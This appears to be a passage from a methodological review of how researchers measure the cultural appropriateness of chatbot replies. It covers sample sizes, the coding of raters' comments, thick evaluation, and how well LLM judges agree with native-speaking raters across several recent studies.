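None of these studies tested whether fluency raises appropriateness scores for chat replies. Thomas's view that listeners judge rudeness more harshly in a fluent speaker suggests that fluency might sometimes lower them. Researchers could test this by adding a few grammatical slips to copies of polite and rude replies, then giving different versions to different raters. If fluency simply has a halo effect, all the copies with slips should score lower. If Thomas was right, and readers treat chatbots as they treat people, the slips should make the rude replies seem less rude.

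### Fifteen scenarios or forty-five

Even if the raters agreed perfectly, an average would depend on which scenarios the researchers happened to write. Fifteen other Japanese conversations would have given somewhat different scores. The usual margin of error for an average, at 95% confidence, is:

margin = t × s / √n

Here n is the number of scenarios and s is the standard deviation of their scores, a measure of how much they vary. The multiplier t is about 2 and shrinks slightly as n grows. If s is 0.8, which is plausible on a five-point scale, the margin with 15 scenarios is 2.14 × 0.8 / √15, or about 0.44. With 45 scenarios, it is about 0.24. Tripling the number of scenarios cuts the margin by only a little less than half because the formula divides by the square root of n. If s were 1.2, the margin for 15 scenarios would rise to about 0.66.

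The Xia study had 15 scenarios in each language, 45 altogether, and its best two groups of models averaged about 4.5 and 3.8. If each group is treated as a single model for simplicity, then with 15 scenarios the first average could plausibly lie between 4.06 and 4.94 and the second between 3.36 and 4.24. Two averages can differ reliably even when their ranges overlap, as these do. If the two averages came from separate sets of 15 scenarios, the gap of 0.7 would have a margin of error of about 0.60, so the plausible range for the gap would only just exclude zero.

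All the models answered the same scenarios, which makes the gaps between their scores easier to estimate. A difficult pun, for example, lowers both models' scores and leaves the gap between them about the same. If two models' scores correlate at 0.5 across scenarios, the margin of error on the gap falls to 0.44 with 15 scenarios and 0.24 with 45. On these assumptions, the gap of 0.7 between the pooled averages is reliable, and a gap of that size within one language is fairly reliable. A gap of 0.2, such as one between two of the leading models, would need 64 scenarios just to equal its margin of error.

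Adding scenarios is often a better use of money than adding raters. Suppose the spread of 0.8 comes partly from real differences between scenarios and partly from quirks in individual reactions, which average out as the panel grows. The table assumes that each source has a variance of 0.48 before any averaging, which gives the spread of 0.8 with three raters.

| Scenarios | Raters for each reply | Ratings per model | Margin |
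|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 45 | 0.44 |
| 15 | 9 | 135 | 0.40 |
| 15 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.38 |
| 45 | 1 | 45 | 0.29 |
| 45 | 3 | 135 | 0.24 |

With 15 scenarios, the margin can't fall below 0.38 however many raters take part, because extra raters only measure the same 15 conversations more precisely. Collecting one rating for each of 45 scenarios gives a margin smaller than 0.38.

A similar argument applies to collecting several replies per prompt. When Parrish and colleagues had models answer the same prompts three times, all three replies got the same verdict on cultural appropriateness for 72 to 83% of the prompts, depending on the country and language. A single reply is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles a particular prompt. The researchers still collected one reply per prompt so that they could cover more prompts.

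The table leaves out differences in how strictly raters score in general, and adding scenarios doesn't reduce them. If raters' strictness has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average strictness of a panel of three has a standard deviation of 0.29, more than double the 0.12 that comes from the choice of scenarios when there are 45. These differences hardly matter for ranking models that the same three people scored, but they matter a great deal for a claim that Japanese speakers in general would give a model 4.5, or that it is better in Turkish than in Cantonese.

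A study can divide the scenarios among more people to reduce both kinds of uncertainty without paying for more ratings. With 45 scenarios in one language and three raters for each, 15 people could take nine scenarios apiece, and the standard deviation from severity would fall from 0.29 to 0.13. Each person should score every model's reply to their nine scenarios, so that a strict rater is equally strict with all the models. With seven models, that is 63 replies per person.

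## Using raters' written comments to explain the scores

Two replies from the bank's Japanese assistant both score 3 out of 5. One answers a question about opening hours in language fit for a formal apology. The other responds to a customer's joke about his dog eating his bank card with instructions for reporting a lost one. A sentence from each rater would show that the first reply is too formal and the second misses the joke, whereas even a precise average over many such replies would not.

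*Rating and Reflecting*, a chapter on assessing speaking, makes the general point that raters can give the same holistic score for different reasons. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in a simpler task. People judged whether a statement followed from a photo's caption, contradicted it or did neither, then judged the same statement against the photo itself. In 391 pairs of judgements, the person gave the same answer both times and gave reasons clear enough to compare. The reason had changed in 157 of these pairs (40%). The photo often supplied new evidence, so two people reading the same chat reply might differ in their reasons less often.

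People also sometimes choose different answers for much the same reason, as *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found. If two raters both write "very formal" but one gives a 4 and the other a 2, they noticed the same thing and differ only in how much they mind it.

### From comments to counts

To use comments as evidence, researchers code them, or sort them into categories. They first ask raters for a reason and for the exact words that bothered them, since "rude" is much less useful than "rude because of *go-kurō-sama*". They then read a sample of the comments and draft categories, each with a definition and an example. Faults that need different repairs should have separate categories, but the largest category in the Saudi idiom study combined wrong register with misleading framing.

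Two people then code the comments independently, measure how well they agree and settle their differences. Finally, they count the comments in each category and compare the counts with the scores.

Suppose raters score four replies from each of two versions of the bank's assistant. All the comments in this table are invented.

| Version | Score | Invented comment | Coder 1 | Coder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
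| A | 4 | "Correct, but a bit much for a question about opening hours." | Too formal | Too formal |
| A | 3 | "Reads like a letter from a law firm." | Too formal | Too formal |
| A | 3 | "Three honorifics in one sentence to tell me yes." | Too formal | Too formal |
| A | 2 | "Such a grand apology for a one-day delay that I felt mocked." | Too formal | Disrespectful |
| B | 4 | "I said the dog ate my card and got the lost-card procedure, honorifics and all." | Missed joke | Missed joke |
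| B | 3 | "I was teasing. It took me literally." | Missed joke | Missed joke |
| B | 3 | "*Go-kurō-sama* is what I say to my staff." | Disrespectful | Disrespectful |
| B | 2 | "It used my first name. I'm sixty-four." | Disrespectful | Disrespectful |

The coders agree on seven of the eight comments. To allow for chance, researchers often report Cohen's kappa, one of the measures that Halpin, in *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding*, describes for this purpose:

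κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, 7/8 or 0.875, and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. Coder 1 used "too formal" for 4/8 of the comments and coder 2 for 3/8, so by chance they would both choose it 4/8 × 3/8 of the time. Adding the same product for the other two categories gives a p<sub>e</sub> of 0.34, so kappa is 0.81. Eight comments are far too few for a stable figure, because kappa would have fallen to 0.60 if coder 2 had also put the dog comment under "too formal" because of the honorifics. Hong and colleagues had a second coder label 100 explanations from each of two datasets, and got kappas of 0.83 and 0.79.

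The disputed comment shows that the definitions need another rule. The customer felt mocked because the reply was too polite. If the coders agree to classify comments by what the reply did rather than how it made the reader feel, this one belongs under "too formal".

Both versions have the same four scores, which average 3. A developer who saw only those numbers might ask for more politeness from both, which would make version A worse. The codes show that A's only fault is being too formal, while B misses jokes and is disrespectful. B's disrespectful replies average 2.5, and its replies that miss jokes average 3.5. If that difference held up in a larger sample, the developer should fix the disrespect first.

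Raters can name different faults in a reply without disagreeing. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic online comments, annotators reviewed their differences and often accepted the other answers as equally correct. On some questions they had given identical answers for only 34% of comments. After they allowed for compatible answers and corrected errors, agreement was at least 72% on every question. So if one rater objects to a reply's first-name greeting and another to its missed joke, researchers should ask whether each accepts the other's complaint before recording a disagreement.

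### Thick evaluation

Comments are harder to code when raters know something is wrong but can't say what. Many such cases are thick errors, cultural faults that people can recognise only by interpreting context or connotation, not by checking a fact. One example is a cheerful offer of more help at the end of a condolence message.

Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, want researchers to learn from a community what counts as a fault instead of applying their own criteria. The term "thick" comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink records that one eye closed, while a thick description explains whether the person was conspiring, flirting or making fun of someone else's wink. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz made thick description the aim of fieldwork. *Culture in the Code* (2026) cites his study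 of Balinese cockfights, where the betting looks irrational to an outsider but makes sense within Balinese social life.

Qadri and colleagues held workshops with 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India, using AI-generated images instead of text. Participants wrote prompts based on their own lives, such as one for Punjabi women in front of a Lahore mosque, and commented individually on the resulting images. The researchers deliberately didn't define what counted as a good representation. Participants then met in groups for about four hours to discuss the images, and the researchers sorted their comments into themes.

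They found five kinds of judgement:

- **Incorrectness:** the image got Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower wrong.
- **Missingness:** images of Sri Lanka, an island, never showed a beach.
- **Specificity:** a sari looked northern or "mainstream" Indian when the viewer expected a regional style.
- **Coherence:** a scene of Sinhalese New Year combined Tamil clothes with Chinese-looking lanterns.
- **Connotation:** every Pakistani man had a beard, which participants linked to Western stereotypes.

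A reader can check the first complaint against a photograph of the Lotus Tower, but judging the others requires knowing how people live and how they would interpret the image.

In their workshops, Qadri and colleagues found several reasons to doubt that a fixed checklist could capture cultural quality. What counts as right depends on the setting. One Pakistani woman said a crop top was "very me" but that she wouldn't expect to see one in a picture of a bazaar. People also want different things from an image. One participant thought ambassadors would prefer a whitewashed Pakistan, while he wanted the stray cats and electricity poles left in. Some knowledge is hard to put into words, and several people could explain their unease only by saying "there's a vibe". Participants also learned new facts through discussion, such as that people in Skardu, in northern Pakistan, celebrate the festival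 of Nauroz with egg-breaking contests.

This is a strong case against a checklist of right answers, but a much weaker one against a checklist of questions. The five kinds of judgement would themselves be a helpful checklist for someone rating the bank's reply. "Connotation", for example, would remind the rater to consider what *go-kurō-sama* implies about the customer, while leaving the answer to them. Qadri and colleagues also want to keep thin measures for matters such as landmarks.

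Thick evaluation takes a four-hour discussion for every few images, which is too slow for thousands of chat replies. Participants can also agree because one of them is confident or senior, so it's good to collect individual comments first, as these researchers did. They don't claim that their five categories apply outside the places they studied, and they leave open how the method should work for text. A sensible compromise is to use discussions to find the categories and a larger group of raters to apply them.

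### Marking up stories about India

Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach to AI-written stories in *TALES*. They first asked 24 people at an Indian academic institution to read GPT-4 stories set in their own regions. Nine discussed the stories in groups of three, and fifteen marked passages that misrepresented their culture and explained why. The researchers and an outside colleague drew 18 codes from the comments, then merged them into seven categories.

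| Category | What the story described | The reader's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | A wedding guest wearing a *mundavalya* | Only the bride and groom wear one |
| Unlikely scenario | The streets of Pune decorated for one wedding | "How rich is the person?" |
| Cliché | Filter coffee as a staple of every South Indian home | Many people prefer tea |
| Oversimplification | Carnatic music from a Kerala temple at dawn | That music is called *sopanam* |
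| Factual error | Desert at the edge of Jodhpur | There is no desert there |
| Linguistic error | *Phuphaji* used for an aunt | The word means an uncle |
| Logical error | A school bus conductor handing out a ticket | School buses don't have tickets |

A single mention of filter coffee would pass a factual check because many South Indians drink it, but the reader objected to the assumption that they all do. The categories would need changes for chat replies because none specifically covers a reply that is too formal or too familiar.

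In the main study, 108 people from 71 places read 540 stories that six models wrote in English and 13 Indian languages. They marked 2,925 passages, an average of 5.42 per story, and 88% of the stories had at least one mark. They assigned each marked passage to a category and could add a comment.

The 88% figure includes marks for spelling, grammar and logic, so it is not the share of stories with a cultural fault. Stories in the languages with the least digital text had about four times as many marks as English stories, mostly because of linguistic errors. A total count would have hidden that stories in those languages had fewer cultural inaccuracies, 0.4 per story compared with 0.8 in English. They also mentioned fewer culturally specific things.

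Readers also rated each story from 1 to 5 for how relatable it was. The rank correlation between this rating and the number of marks was only −0.27, so counting faults can't replace asking readers for their overall reaction.

Comparing models by marks per story can also be misleading. Llama 3.3 had the fewest (3.5, against 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro), but its stories were only about half as long as Gemini's, so it had more marks per sentence. Readers also found Gemini's stories more relatable (4.1 against 3.3). Bhagat and colleagues suggest that Llama avoided mistakes by writing generic stories with few cultural details, but both models mentioned 2.1 culturally specific things per sentence.

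Bhagat and colleagues chose not to measure agreement between coders because they considered the interpretation of cultural comments subjective. McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, note that researchers often debate whether to establish reliability in qualitative work. Not measuring agreement makes sense when the aim is to discover what kinds of fault exist, because one perceptive reader can find a fault that everybody else missed. It is harder to defend once researchers report how common each fault is, since the counts then depend on who assigned the categories. The main study also had only one reader per story, so we don't know how many of the 2,925 marks a second reader would have made. *JuICE* (2026), a later collection of cultural errors in models' answers, had a second native speaker check each person's marks.

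The comments also helped test why the models made mistakes. For example, when one story put a statue in the wrong place in Manipur, a reader gave the right location, and GPT-4.1 turned the correction into a quiz question. After people checked the questions, 1,683 remained. On average, the six models correctly answered 77% of the English questions and 60% of those in Indian languages. GPT-4.1 correctly answered 76% of the English questions based on errors in its own stories. Guessing helped because some questions had only two or a few possible answers, but the models had evidently learned many of the facts that they got wrong in the stories.

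### Why Nigerian and Indian raters objected

Comments can also help explain why groups of raters label the same reply differently. In *DIASAFETY-CC*, Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar had three Nigerian and three Indian volunteers label 1,095 short English exchanges between a user and a chatbot as safe or unsafe, and give a reason of up to 150 characters for each label. The researchers did not accept reasons such as "The statement is offensive", which don't make clear whether the user or the chatbot was at fault.

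In the original dataset, 501 of these exchanges were labelled unsafe, while the new raters labelled 959 unsafe. Part of the increase comes from the scoring rule, which counts a three-three split as unsafe. Another possible cause is that classifiers produced the original labels for two of the five categories. But the number of unsafe labels rose by a similar proportion in the other three categories, from 263 to 513 out of 542.

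The labels show that the new raters were stricter, and their reasons suggest what they were strict about:

- **Silence.** When a user swore and the chatbot politely ignored it, raters often treated the silence as agreement. A classifier that looks only for polite wording would miss this, because the reply itself contains nothing rude.
- **Hedged medical advice.** In one exchange, the chatbot said it wasn't sure whether a patient needed steroids, then warned that the patient's blood pressure would "skyrocket" without them. Raters found such advice alarming even when the chatbot admitted uncertainty or showed empathy.
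- **Sarcasm.** A user asked which humans don't deserve the right to life, and the chatbot answered with a sarcastic remark about opponents of abortion. Ajayi and colleagues say the raters missed the humour. But one Nigerian rater wrote that the "sarcastic response can upset people", so that rater saw the sarcasm and disliked it. Making the joke more obvious might help someone who missed it, but it wouldn't satisfy this rater.

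Ajayi and colleagues suggest that some cultures approve of confronting bad behaviour more than of tactfully ignoring it. That would explain the objections to silence, but the instructions might too. Under the instructions, raters had to label a reply unsafe if it agreed with a toxic prompt or made a statement reserved for professionals, and many of the printed reasons use similar language. However, the original raters had much the same guidelines, so the instructions alone don't explain the gap.

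Six volunteers, four living abroad, are also too few to represent two countries. Kappa was only 0.19 among the Nigerians and 0.42 among the Indians, so the three Nigerians hardly shared a standard. The reasons the raters gave are better treated as hypotheses about what offends people, which larger groups could test.

### When comments mislead

When comments are optional, as they were for Xia and colleagues, raters are more likely to write about unusual replies. Suppose 20 of 100 replies have serious faults, and raters comment on half of those but only a tenth of the rest. Replies with serious faults will then receive 10 of the 18 comments, or 56%, although they make up only 20% of the replies. When comments are required only for low scores, as in *CultureConverse*, raters don't have to explain why they gave a reply a 5.

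It is better to require comments on a random sample of replies, whatever their scores. For the interviews in *Rater variation in the assessment of speech acts*, the researcher picked eight students at random and asked the raters to explain their scores for all 64 of those students' requests and opinions. A study with 945 ratings could ask for comments on one in five, or 189. Requiring a comment every time encourages stock phrases. In the safety study, one Indian rater gave the same reason, word for word, for two quite different exchanges.

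Raters may also invent an acceptable reason for a score they gave on instinct. For example, someone who dislikes chatbots might blame a verb ending for a low score. Raters also tend to favour particular kinds of explanation. Hong and colleagues compared four annotators of largely the same items and found that one relied on inferences from background knowledge in 54% of explanations, while two others did so in 20% or less. Researchers should therefore check whether a common complaint comes from many raters or from one who makes it repeatedly.

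Asking raters for their reason together with the score, as both Riedler and Hong's sources did, gives them less time to rationalise. The reason may still be false, because a person can make one up in seconds. An experiment is a stronger check. If raters blame *go-kurō-sama* for a low score, the researchers can replace it with *arigatō gozaimasu*, an ordinary polite "thank you", and show the new version to other raters. If the score hardly rises, something else was wrong with the reply.

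Authors can quote the comments that suit their argument and leave out the rest. Xia and colleagues mention a few comments without saying how many raters made similar ones, and Ajayi and colleagues inspected the reasons by hand without counting them. Ajayi and colleagues did release their full dataset, including the reasons, so readers can look for counterexamples. Authors can also report how many comments fall into each category, pick quotations at random from each one, and use a coder who doesn't know which model wrote each reply.

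Translating a comment can erase the distinction the rater was making. A Japanese rater might call a reply *katai* (stiff) or *yosoyososhii* (distant, as if to a stranger), and a hurried translator could render both as "too formal", even though the stiff reply might need simpler sentences and the distant one more warmth. *JuICE* had a language model rewrite its annotators' explanations in consistent English, which makes them easier to sort but risks losing such distinctions. Native speakers should code the comments in the original language, and authors should print the original wording beside any translated quotation.

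## Whether a language model can do the rating

Developers increasingly use LLM judges in place of native-speaking raters, mostly because of cost. Tan and colleagues had a judge score 14,610 conversations for each of 18 models, about 263,000 in all. If three people had each spent five minutes on every conversation, the work would have taken almost 66,000 hours, and the researchers would have had to find raters in ten countries. Developers who train a model on such scores also need new ones throughout training, faster than any human panel could supply them.

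Few researchers have checked how well LLM judges work outside English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched a large archive of language-technology research and found 650 papers that mention them. Only 33 of those papers used LLM judges in multilingual work or for languages with little digital text, and only one of the 33 combined the verdicts of several judges.

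To replace a native speaker, a model has to mark down the bank's *go-kurō-sama deshita*, even though the sentence has no grammatical or factual mistakes. A model that would write the phrase to a customer may also approve of it, and Xia and colleagues warn that a judge can share the weaknesses of the model it scores. But a model can also be better at judging than at writing, because a request to judge hints that there may be a problem. GPT-4o, for instance, connected lilies with funerals in Japan only when asked whether the flowers were suitable.

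### Marking the errors in *JuICE*

*JuICE*, released in May 2026, is the most direct test of whether model judges detect what native speakers detect. Three models wrote 1,050 responses to requests for stories, creative ideas and practical advice, set in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia or Bangladesh. The American responses are in English. Half of the others are in English and half are in the country's main language. Before annotation, another model corrected the grammar so that simple slips wouldn't take up all the annotators' attention.

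The researchers recruited 44 native speakers. Two of them read each response, highlighted any words that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong, and explained why. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did the same. People then checked all the highlighted passages, with the second annotator checking the first one's and both checking the models'. A passage stayed in the dataset only if everyone who checked it agreed, which left 7,470 passages.

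One Indonesian story treats the scent of jasmine as a sign of peace, but to many Indonesians, especially in Java, a sudden smell of it suggests a spirit or a death.

Ten models then looked for the errors themselves. A model rarely highlights exactly the same words as a person, so the researchers divided the number of words the two spans shared by the total number of words covered by either span, and counted a match if the result was above 0.2. For example, suppose the validated span is the nine words "The scent of jasmine, typically a harbinger of peace". A model that highlights "scent of jasmine" shares three of the nine words, so it scores 0.33 and gets credit. A model that highlights only "jasmine" scores 0.11 and gets no credit. Because only the highlighted words count, a model can also get credit for objecting to the right words for the wrong reasons.

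Precision (P) is the share of a judge's spans that match a validated error, and recall (R) is the share of validated errors that the judge finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A judge that highlighted everything would have perfect recall but poor precision. The table shows five of the ten judges.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
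| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open) | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

The best F1, 0.51, is poor, but a native speaker working alone wouldn't score 1 either, since annotators rejected between 13% and 36% of the errors that a fellow native speaker had highlighted, depending on the country and language. The results include no human score for comparison. The precision scoring is also somewhat strict, because the dataset doesn't list every error and some apparent false alarms may be real errors that nobody had validated.

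The recall figures, on the other hand, probably overstate how well Gemini and GPT do. Two closely related models helped build the dataset, and together they proposed about eight errors per response, more than the people did. When the researchers counted only the errors that native speakers had found, Gemini 3 Flash had the best recall, 0.48, which means it missed more than half of them. The best F1 on this subset was 0.26, but that number is hard to interpret because a judge presumably loses precision when it finds a genuine error that only a model had found before.

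### Errors with nothing wrong on the page

The judges did best on errors that a person could check in a dictionary or an encyclopaedia. The table gives the range of recall among the six judges with the highest F1.

| Kind of error | Example | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language error | Indonesian soy milk called by the word for the bean | 0.36 to 0.72 |
| Factual error | A degree that an Indonesian university doesn't offer | 0.38 to 0.69 |
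| Wrong scope | Islamic study treated as a synonym for all religious activity | 0.28 to 0.47 |
| Connotation | Jasmine as a sign of peace | 0.25 to 0.55 |
| Missing context | A football fan in a Seoul sports bar holding a soda, not a beer | 0.19 to 0.31 |

The last three are thick errors, which made up 46.5% of the errors found by people, 39.1% of those found by Gemini 3 Pro and 24.0% of those found by GPT-5.1. A developer who relied on GPT-5.1 alone would conclude that the model being rated had mostly spelling and factual problems.

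Giving judges definitions and examples of each kind of error raised Gemma's recall from 0.34 to 0.39 but lowered its precision from 0.60 to 0.52, so its F1 rose by only 0.01. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, similar guidance raised recall for thick cultural errors by about 12 percentage points, but F1 fell slightly. Whether the higher recall is worth the extra false alarms depends on how the judge's output is used. A false alarm takes a minute to deal with if a native speaker checks every flag, but if the flags go straight into training, the model being trained learns to avoid things that were fine.

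Gemma found fewer errors in four of the five thick categories when it was given only examples of language and factual errors.

*JuICE* contains no dialogue, so it can't show whether a model judge would flag the bank's thank-you. Its annotators were mostly young and connected with universities (eight of the ten Koreans were under 25), so the answer key may omit errors that only a sixty-year-old would mind. The model judges date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may find more errors.

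### Applying a norm and recognising one

Several other studies report far better agreement between judges and people. The likely explanation is that their judges had an easier job.

Sadr and colleagues labelled 50 replies from TaarofBench by hand, and GPT-4 gave the same label to 47 of them (94%). But GPT-4's prompt stated the behaviour that custom calls for. In a scenario where a boss offers coffee, for example, GPT-4 only has to tell a refusal from an acceptance, which it could do without any knowledge of Iran.

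In the Xia study, GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and cultural adequacy, without a reference answer or a statement of the relevant custom. Its scores correlated with people's at about 0.6. Some of that correlation probably comes from easy cases, since the replies ranged from GPT-4o's to those of a small model that often misunderstood slang. GPT-4 was also one of the seven models it rated. Xia and colleagues gave its scores little weight and recommended native raters.

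| Study | What the judge received | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Sadr and colleagues | The expected behaviour | 94% of 50 labels |
| Guo and colleagues (*CARE*) | A human reference answer and guidelines | Correlation of 0.93 |
| Tan and colleagues | Success criteria and a list of taboos | 90.1% within one point |
| Xia and colleagues | No stated norm | Correlation of about 0.6 |

Applying a norm means comparing a reply with a written standard, whereas recognising one means working out from the situation which expectations apply, including any that nobody thought to list. Native speakers recognise norms without effort when they wince at a phrase. High agreement on applying written norms is weak evidence of an ability to recognise unwritten ones.

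The table can't prove that the stated norm made the difference, because the four studies used different judges, tasks and measures. A proper test would have one judge rate the same replies with and without being told the norm.

The 90.1% is also less impressive than it looks. Tan and colleagues compare it with 87.5% for pairs of human raters, but the judge was matched against the consensus of three people, which is steadier than one person's ratings and so easier to match. On a five-point scale, "within one point" usually covers three of the five possible scores. The conversations in this check also came from assistants that had seen the hidden guidance, so serious offences were probably rarer than in the main test. Tan and colleagues consider the judge good enough for comparing models overall, but not a replacement for experts on what is culturally right.

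A reply can also satisfy a stated norm and still be wrong. *JuICE* had a judge check whether each of 210 responses reflected the custom behind the question. The 98 that passed still contained 6.1 validated errors on average, compared with 8.6 for those that failed. One custom was that Koreans often eat garlic bread sweet. The response passed, but it claimed that modern Korean bakeries sometimes put black garlic in chocolate truffles or ice cream, and Korean annotators knew of no such desserts.

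People still have to do the hardest part of the work, which is writing down the norms, and the judge will apply any mistakes they make. A judge that follows TaarofBench's disputed answer key perfectly will mark down an employee for mentioning a seafood allergy. The 94% measures how well GPT-4 follows the key, so it doesn't show whether the key is right.

### One rubric in several communities

Some model judges seem to recognise norms that nobody has spelled out, at least for some communities. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) had 19 people from five African communities score illustrated AI-written stories about everyday life with diabetes from 0 to 100. Five model judges, including GPT-5.5, scored the same 199 stories with the same general rubric and no examples from the communities.

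The judges' scores correlated with people's at 0.82 to 0.89 for stories about the Luo of western Kenya, and at 0.67 to 0.80 for stories about the Hausa of northern Nigeria. For the AmaXhosa of South Africa, no judge's correlation was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For the Xichangana community in Mozambique, the judges scored the stories 35 to 45 points too high. A developer who had checked the judges only on Luo and Hausa stories would have had good reason to trust them, and would have missed the large errors on the Xichangana stories.

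The stories about Xichangana speakers were in Portuguese and the rest were in English, so the language may explain part of the failure there. The correlations are also rough, since there were about 40 stories per community. Ochieng and colleagues conclude that developers should check a judge against each community separately. If a judge overrates every model by the same amount, subtracting that amount corrects the scores, but people have to measure it first.

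Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, found the same mixture of good ranking and inflated scores. A native-speaking linguist and Gemini 2.0 Flash each scored 1,238 answers about Igbo culture from 0 to 2 on four qualities. They agreed closely on language quality (a weighted kappa of 0.83) but hardly at all on cultural accuracy (about 0.11). On whether an answer suited the situation, they ranked the answers in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.88) but gave the same score only 22% of the time. Gemini's scores averaged 0.79 points higher, a large gap on a two-point range. Because there was only one human rater, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from Gemini's leniency rather than the linguist's strictness.

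Language model judges don't always rate even language quality reliably. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), which covers Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, judges' scores correlated with native speakers' at 0.46 for grammar but only 0.16 for the correctness of the Bashkir, which was not statistically significant. The judges' average scores also covered a narrower range, from 1.89 to 2.89, compared with 1.16 to 3.82 for native speakers. On correctness of the Bashkir, the judges rated GPT-2, a model from 2019, above a modern Russian model that native speakers preferred.

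### The warmth of an email

A reply's effect on the reader includes how warm or competent its writer seems. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) measured this for both people and language-model judges. The study used emails in which learners of Japanese ask for a recommendation letter or a later deadline, or decline a request, along with native speakers' rewrites of the same emails.

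In the human experiment, 1,536 Japanese people each read one email and rated its writer from 1 to 5 on nine statements. The statements form three scales: fluency, status (intelligent, competent, educated) and solidarity (approachable, trustworthy, considerate). Six models rated 145 pairs of emails on the same statements. The table shows how much lower the learners' emails scored than the native versions.

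| Scale | Japanese raters | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Status | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Solidarity | 0.49 | about 0.22 |

All six models rated the learners lower on every scale, and five had the largest gap in fluency and the smallest in solidarity, as people did. But every model understated the solidarity gap, with PLaMo Prime 2.1, a Japanese model, coming closest at 0.38. Orita and colleagues suggest that the models depend on what they can recover from the wording, while people also react to the writer as an outsider. The native speakers may also have fixed some awkward politeness when they rewrote the emails, in which case people were partly reacting to register.

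A judge that stands in for readers needs to predict how they will react, prejudices included, although less prejudice would be welcome in a judge used for hiring. Here, it would have detected the clumsy Japanese but underestimated how much colder the writer seemed to readers.

The study also reports that models scored learners differently by native language in 17 of 18 comparisons, whereas people didn't score them differently. This contrast is less certain because each person rated only one email, so human scores vary widely for reasons unrelated to the text, and real differences are harder to detect. The human result closest to significance had a p-value of 0.055, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

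People wrote these emails, and a chatbot's Japanese seldom contains a learner's mistakes. The experiment doesn't show how judges would score a fluent reply that is too cold.

### Whole conversations

In *MEDAL*, Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2025) tested language models as judges of chatbot dialogues. Models played both user and chatbot in English, Chinese, German, French, Portuguese and Spanish. Human annotators read 100 dialogues per language, marked faults such as irrelevance or a lack of empathy, and gave the chatbot an overall score from 1 to 5. The overall scores from six model judges had correlations of 0.27 to 0.45 with the human scores.

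In one English dialogue, a user saddened by the decline of organised religion asks for recent data on religious trends. The chatbot asks whether she has seen any figures, and later talks sympathetically about the need for community. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the chatbot a 5 and praised it for addressing her questions, but the human annotator gave it 3.5 because it never answered her.

All the judges were good at identifying dialogues without faults, with an F1 above 0.8. But most dialogues lack a given fault, so a judge that never reported a fault would also score well. Even the best judges had an F1 below 0.4 at finding failures of empathy, common sense or relevance. GPT-4.1, one of the best, also had an advantage because the researchers had used its judgments to choose which dialogues to include.

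Low agreement among the human annotators partly explains why the model judges do poorly. Alpha for the overall score between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.26 in Chinese to 0.47 in English, and no judge can closely match people who don't match each other. However, annotators were much better than the judges at finding the faults that other annotators found, so disagreement among people doesn't fully explain the judges' failures.

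Older automatic measures also depend on the standard they are given, so a good translation can score badly when that standard is poor. In *Prompt-Based Interventions and Evaluation Challenges in Culturally Aware Dialogue Translation* (March 2026), Fong and Hayashi had a small Llama model translate casual and business conversations between Japanese and English. They scored the results with COMET, a program trained to imitate human ratings of translations, which compares each line with a human reference translation. For one deferential Japanese reply, the reference was "Yes I believe so", and COMET scored the deferential "Yes, I believe I do" higher than "Yes, I do" (0.921 against 0.830). But for another line, the reference was too literal, and a translation that improved on it scored lower than a plainer one.

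It also compares conversations line by line. The model sometimes split a long turn into several short ones, and the mismatched lines lowered its score even though the short turns often sounded more natural. Even in the highest-scoring dialogues, only about half the lines were free of errors.

Human annotators in this study put 41% of all errors under the checklist label "Unnatural Style". That label didn't distinguish stiff, literal phrasing from the habit of translating several different Japanese acknowledgements as "yeah", although the two problems need different repairs. Fong and Hayashi used one small model and didn't measure agreement between annotators, so their percentages are only a rough guide.

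### Dividing the work

A developer can save people's time without leaving all the rating to a model. Rules should handle whatever can be decided from the wording alone, as in LoCar's check of Korean sentence endings. A bank could also block *go-kurō-sama* in messages to customers. Such rules cost almost nothing to run and always give the same answer for the same text. But they would miss the passenger who politely accepts a free taxi ride, and they would wrongly block an assistant that is explaining to a learner what *go-kurō-sama* means.

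An LLM judge can apply norms that native speakers have written, such as declining the first offer, to far more replies than people could read, but it will miss faults that those norms don't cover. A second, open-ended prompt can be used to get the judge's suggestions of what a local reader might object to, which people then check. *JuICE* provides some support for this second use, since its annotators accepted between 84% and 93% of the errors that the two models proposed. People had overlooked many of these errors, although a confident written explanation may have persuaded some annotators to agree.

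People need to write the norms, check the flagged replies and read a random sample of the unflagged ones. The random sample is the easiest step to skip, but without it a developer can't know what the judge misses.

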